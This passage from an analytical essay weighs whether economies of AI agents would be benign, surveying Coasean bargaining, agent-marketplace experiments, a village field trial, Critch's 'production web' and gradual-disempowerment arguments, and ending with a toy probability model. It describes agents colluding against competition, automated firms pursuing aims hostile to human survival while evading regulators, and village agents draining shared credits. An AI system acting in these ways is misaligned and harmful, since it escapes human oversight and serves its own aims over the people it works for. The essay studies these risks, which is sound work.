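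George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1990 that this problem grows with the size of the group. When everyone must consent and nobody can verify what a change is worth to the others, the chance of agreement can fall towards zero in large groups, even if the change would benefit the group overall. Krier also proposes charging people in proportion to the price they name, which would discourage exaggeration. But homeowners who planned to demand a lot would not voluntarily join a club with this rule, so a government would probably have to impose the charge.

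Readers who replied to Krier on the Cosmos Institute's website raised other difficulties. One feared that people with more powerful agents would cheat those with weaker ones and evade enforcement. Krier expects customers to abandon disloyal agents quickly because switching will be very easy. But in Anthropic's office market, the people with weaker agents did not seem to notice that they had a reason to switch. Another reader observed that the effort a task takes can be useful. For example, an application that takes an evening to write shows an employer that the applicant wants the job.

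Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, also expect the costs of using markets to fall sharply. Agents could choose phone contracts that fit how people actually use their phones, which would hurt firms that profit from customers' misjudgments. They could rank thousands of jobs for a person. Labour markets could then use matching procedures that leave no worker and employer who would both prefer each other to their assigned matches. These markets have seldom used such procedures because ranking so many options takes people too much effort.

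But Shahidi and colleagues warn of congestion. Suppose 1,000 people each apply to five of 100 employers. The average employer receives 50 applications and, at five minutes each, needs about four hours to read them. If agents instead apply to every employer on each person's behalf, each employer receives 1,000 applications and needs 83 hours. Every applicant's agent has acted sensibly, yet employers may choose worse candidates than before. Sellers may also make their prices harder to compare. Many economists once expected the internet to eliminate price differences for the same product, but it largely didn't. Shahidi and colleagues therefore treat the net effect on welfare as an open empirical question.

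In a published reply, Rothschild objects to the common practice of comparing agents with a nearly all-knowing ideal, when they would really replace hurried and forgetful people. The objection is fair, and it fits with judging an order against realistic alternatives. In Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace*, a simulated market, agents on strong models such as GPT-5 came close to the best possible outcomes for customers when they had good search results, but did worse when the search results were poor.

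### A village with 239 agents

A field test in June 2026 put part of Krier's vision into practice. Cosmos Institute's *Coasean bargaining in the real world* names Krier's essay as one of its inspirations. The organizers of a month-long gathering in California offered participants personal agents that could recommend events, arrange introductions and take part in community decisions.

Cosmos Institute's *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened* reports that the agents found 9,688 possible connections between people and suggested 572 of them, of which people took up 147. Some participants soon had more promising conversations than they had time for, and arranging the meetings became a burden. Agents also used up a shared supply of credits that paid for access to the underlying models. The organizers concluded that agents that serve their own users well do not automatically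 serve the group.

Participants also created 82 AI personas to help divide $10,000 among 35 proposals. One owner said their persona voted much as they would have, while another had to correct a vote. Nobody asked the owners to confirm the final allocation.

The stakes were low, the people were unusually keen on technology, and a fixed allowance of credits for each agent would probably have prevented the shortage. But the shortage arose within weeks among people who knew one another and meant no harm, so good intentions alone are a poor basis for an optimistic prior.

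### Law instead of shared values

The economist Robin Hanson gives a reason for optimism that might hold even if AI systems came to have their own aims. He argues that people should worry less about AIs' values than about whether humans and AIs share a law that protects property and settles disputes. Similarly, someone choosing a country to retire to would care much more about low prices and safety from theft than about how its residents answer surveys about values. If AIs rely on the shared law to keep the peace among themselves, they have a reason not to weaken it by robbing humans.

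In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson applies the idea to change over time. He suggests that older generations pay younger ones, under enforceable contracts, to preserve particular loyalties. He thinks this would be easier and safer than the ideal of proving that AI systems, and every system they go on to create, will always have benign values. Salib and Goldstein's proposal to give AIs contract and property rights belongs to the same tradition.

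The comparison with retirement is weaker than it looks, since workers support laws that protect pensioners partly because they expect to grow old themselves, and AIs won't become human. Rulers have also robbed one group while protecting the property of others. The Portuguese Inquisition kept seizing property even though the seizures damaged trade well beyond its victims. Hanson's argument is most convincing while humans and AIs share so many contracts that excluding humans from the law would alarm many AIs as well.

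### Processes that nobody controls

Pessimists often grant that most agents may behave well, but doubt that this is enough. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Andrew Critch, 2021) describes processes that tend to reach the same result no matter who carries out each step. A group walking to a restaurant is a harmless example. It makes little difference who is in front, and if one person wanders off, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up.

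Critch's main example is a "production web". Companies adopt software that manages staff better than people do, and those that refuse fall behind. The automated companies trade increasingly with one another, too fast for regulators to follow. For years people enjoy cheap goods, which makes it hard to argue that anyone is being harmed. By the time people realize that the companies' aims conflict with human survival, they depend on them too much to stop them. The companies eventually use up resources that people need but machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

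Software replaces managers first in one version of the story and engineers first in another. In a third, banks automate to keep up, and countries with strict rules relax them to avoid losing business. The versions end the same way because the competitive pressure is the same, so shutting down or correcting one company would not change the outcome. Critch recommends reducing the pressure and designing more cooperative ways for companies to interact, as well as making individual systems safe. Critch adds that some processes of this kind protect people, and that competition among regulators to find better rules might be one.

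Critch does not estimate how likely these stories are. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied that a company whose AI served its shareholders could automate and compete as well as the rest, and asked when such a company would start to act against the shareholders. It might never do so, but they could still be harmed. The ten firms in the earlier example each served their own interests by delegating to agents, and all ended up worse off. The remaining disagreement is whether shareholders with excellent AI advisers would foresee such harm and agree in time on a limit.

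Lewis Hammond and colleagues (2025) classify the dangers more systematically in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. Agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate. Agents with different goals may fight when they could both gain from a deal. And agents may collude when people need them to compete. The paper also lists seven factors that make such failures more likely, including selection pressures, network effects and difficulty in making commitments. Some of these failures already occur in experiments, as in the simulated bank runs and the matching prices described earlier. But one could write a similar list for human markets, so the classification helps people look for failures but doesn't help them estimate how many to expect.

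### When institutions no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al.) poses a more fundamental challenge to the argument by inheritance. It argues that economies, states and cultures have served people tolerably well because they could not run without human participation. American consumers account for about 70% of the country's spending, and workers have received about 60% of its income for over a century. People influence these systems deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott. But even when they don't, employers have to attract workers, and governments need citizens who can pay taxes.

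Kulveit and colleagues concede that past societies have done appalling things, including genocide. But those societies still relied on people, and tended to collapse if they could not meet basic human needs. If AI can do nearly all work better and more cheaply, that limit disappears. Every past order had this limit, so none is evidence of how an order would behave without it.

Suppose an economy produces 100 and workers receive 60. AI then raises output to 1,000, but workers' share falls to 5%, so they receive 50. A 20% tax on the other 950, paid out to workers, would bring their income to 240, four times what they started with. Many would also own shares in the companies. The outcome therefore depends on ownership and taxes. Kulveit and colleagues fear that a state funded by AI profits would have little reason to keep representing people who no longer paid for it. Companies that gained from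 replacing workers could also use their money to influence policy and public opinion.

States that live on oil revenue offer a rough test, because they need less from their citizens. Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth was associated with less democracy. In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over time and found no general tendency for oil to make them more authoritarian. Norway was a firm democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This gives some hope that good institutions can outlast a government's need for its taxpayers, though even oil states need soldiers, police and officials.

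*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that cultures have had to keep people productive, and therefore alive, and that AI could remove this constraint. But it argues that people can come to understand a gradual problem and respond as it develops. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) questions another assumption, that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. Unrest or falling demand might disrupt the investment and supply chains that AI depends on. This could prevent permanent disempowerment, though the outcome would hardly be benign.

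Personal AI representatives of the kind Krier imagines are another possible answer. Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, thinks they would help only marginally, because companies and states would have AI too. For illustration, Kulveit supposes individuals now have 60% of the power to shape events, companies 20% and states 20%. If AI doubled what individuals could do but multiplied what companies and states could do by five, individuals' share would fall to 37.5%. Companies may gain more because they currently have to divide their thinking among many people who coordinate badly, a handicap that AI could remove. Individuals in this example can still do twice as much as before, but their smaller share becomes harmful when they compete with companies or states over land, energy or laws.

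Kulveit and colleagues describe gradual disempowerment as a substantial risk. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, treats it as the baseline even if developers learn to make AI do what its users want. He thinks humans would be unlikely to survive it for long. That is a strong prior to base on a mechanism nobody has observed at full scale. People would enter the transition with votes, property and legal control over the machines, and the argument holds only if they lose all three.

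Part of the disagreement is about timing. Shahidi and colleagues explicitly set aside superintelligent AI, while Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with AI that outperforms people at almost everything. One can, without contradiction, expect shopping agents to be useful next year and fear a later economy that doesn't need human workers.

### The institutions in the prior

The optimists and pessimists make different forecasts, but both see a need for institutions. Krier wants the state to enforce contracts, define rights and ban actions too dangerous to put a price on. Critch wants better mechanisms for cooperation, and Kulveit thinks that protecting individuals will require something like a state committed to empowering them. Shahidi and colleagues write that the effect of AI agents will depend on collective choices about agent design, market structure and regulation. On this third view,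 the right prior for AI agents depends on the institutions they act under.

Experiments support this view, at least for small markets. Adding commitments made simulated bank runs much rarer among the same models, and GPT-5 agents did far better in a call market than when they bargained in pairs. Asking how well these agents do "by default" isn't useful, because someone always has to choose the rules.

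But this view can also become a way to avoid making a forecast, and one still has to guess whether anyone will build the right institutions in time. The precedents are mixed. Regulators began halting individual shares within weeks of the 2010 flash crash, but the United States introduced federal deposit insurance only after thousands of banks had failed. Learning from disasters works if the early ones are small and the people who suffer from them still have the power to change the rules. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, people may gradually lose that power.

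### An estimate in three parts

A simple calculation shows how an overall prior depends on these disagreements. Let *a* be the chance that an order is benign if it meets the conditions, *b* the chance if it does not, and *c* the chance that AI agent ecosystems will meet them. The chance of a benign order is then

*P* = *ca* + (1 − *c*)*b*.

If *a* is 80%, *b* is 30% and *c* is 40%, the answer is 0.32 + 0.18 = 50%. These numbers are illustrative, but changing them shows which arguments matter most.

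| Assumption | *a* | *b* | *c* | Chance of a benign order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 80% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| Harmful orders that met the conditions left half as much evidence | 67% | 30% | 40% | 45% |
| Cheap bargaining makes up for some missing conditions | 80% | 50% | 40% | 62% |
| Institutions stop needing people | 50% | 10% | 40% | 26% |
| Any one of nine conditions can be missing | 80% | 30% | 77% | 69% |
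| Competition prevents anyone from building what is missing | 80% | 30% | 10% | 35% |

Better historical research, especially studies of orders that met the conditions and failed anyway, would mostly change *a*. Experiments that remove one condition at a time could change *b* by showing how well agents cope without it. Laws, technical standards and the behaviour of large platforms change *c*, the number people can influence most directly. Kulveit and colleagues' argument lowers both *a* and *b*, because an economy could have secure property, free exit and accurate prices and still have no use for most people.

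The gap between *a* and *b* matters more for deciding what to do than the overall probability of a benign order. With the starting numbers, raising *c* by 20 percentage points makes a benign order 10 points more likely. Someone who puts *a* at 55% and *b* at 5% has a much lower prior, 25%, but would expect the same 10-point improvement. An optimist who puts them at 90% and 80% would expect only 2 points and may reasonably prefer to leave agents alone. A pessimist who puts them at 15% and 5% would also expect only 2 points, but has a strong reason to try to delay or prevent a world of many AI agents.
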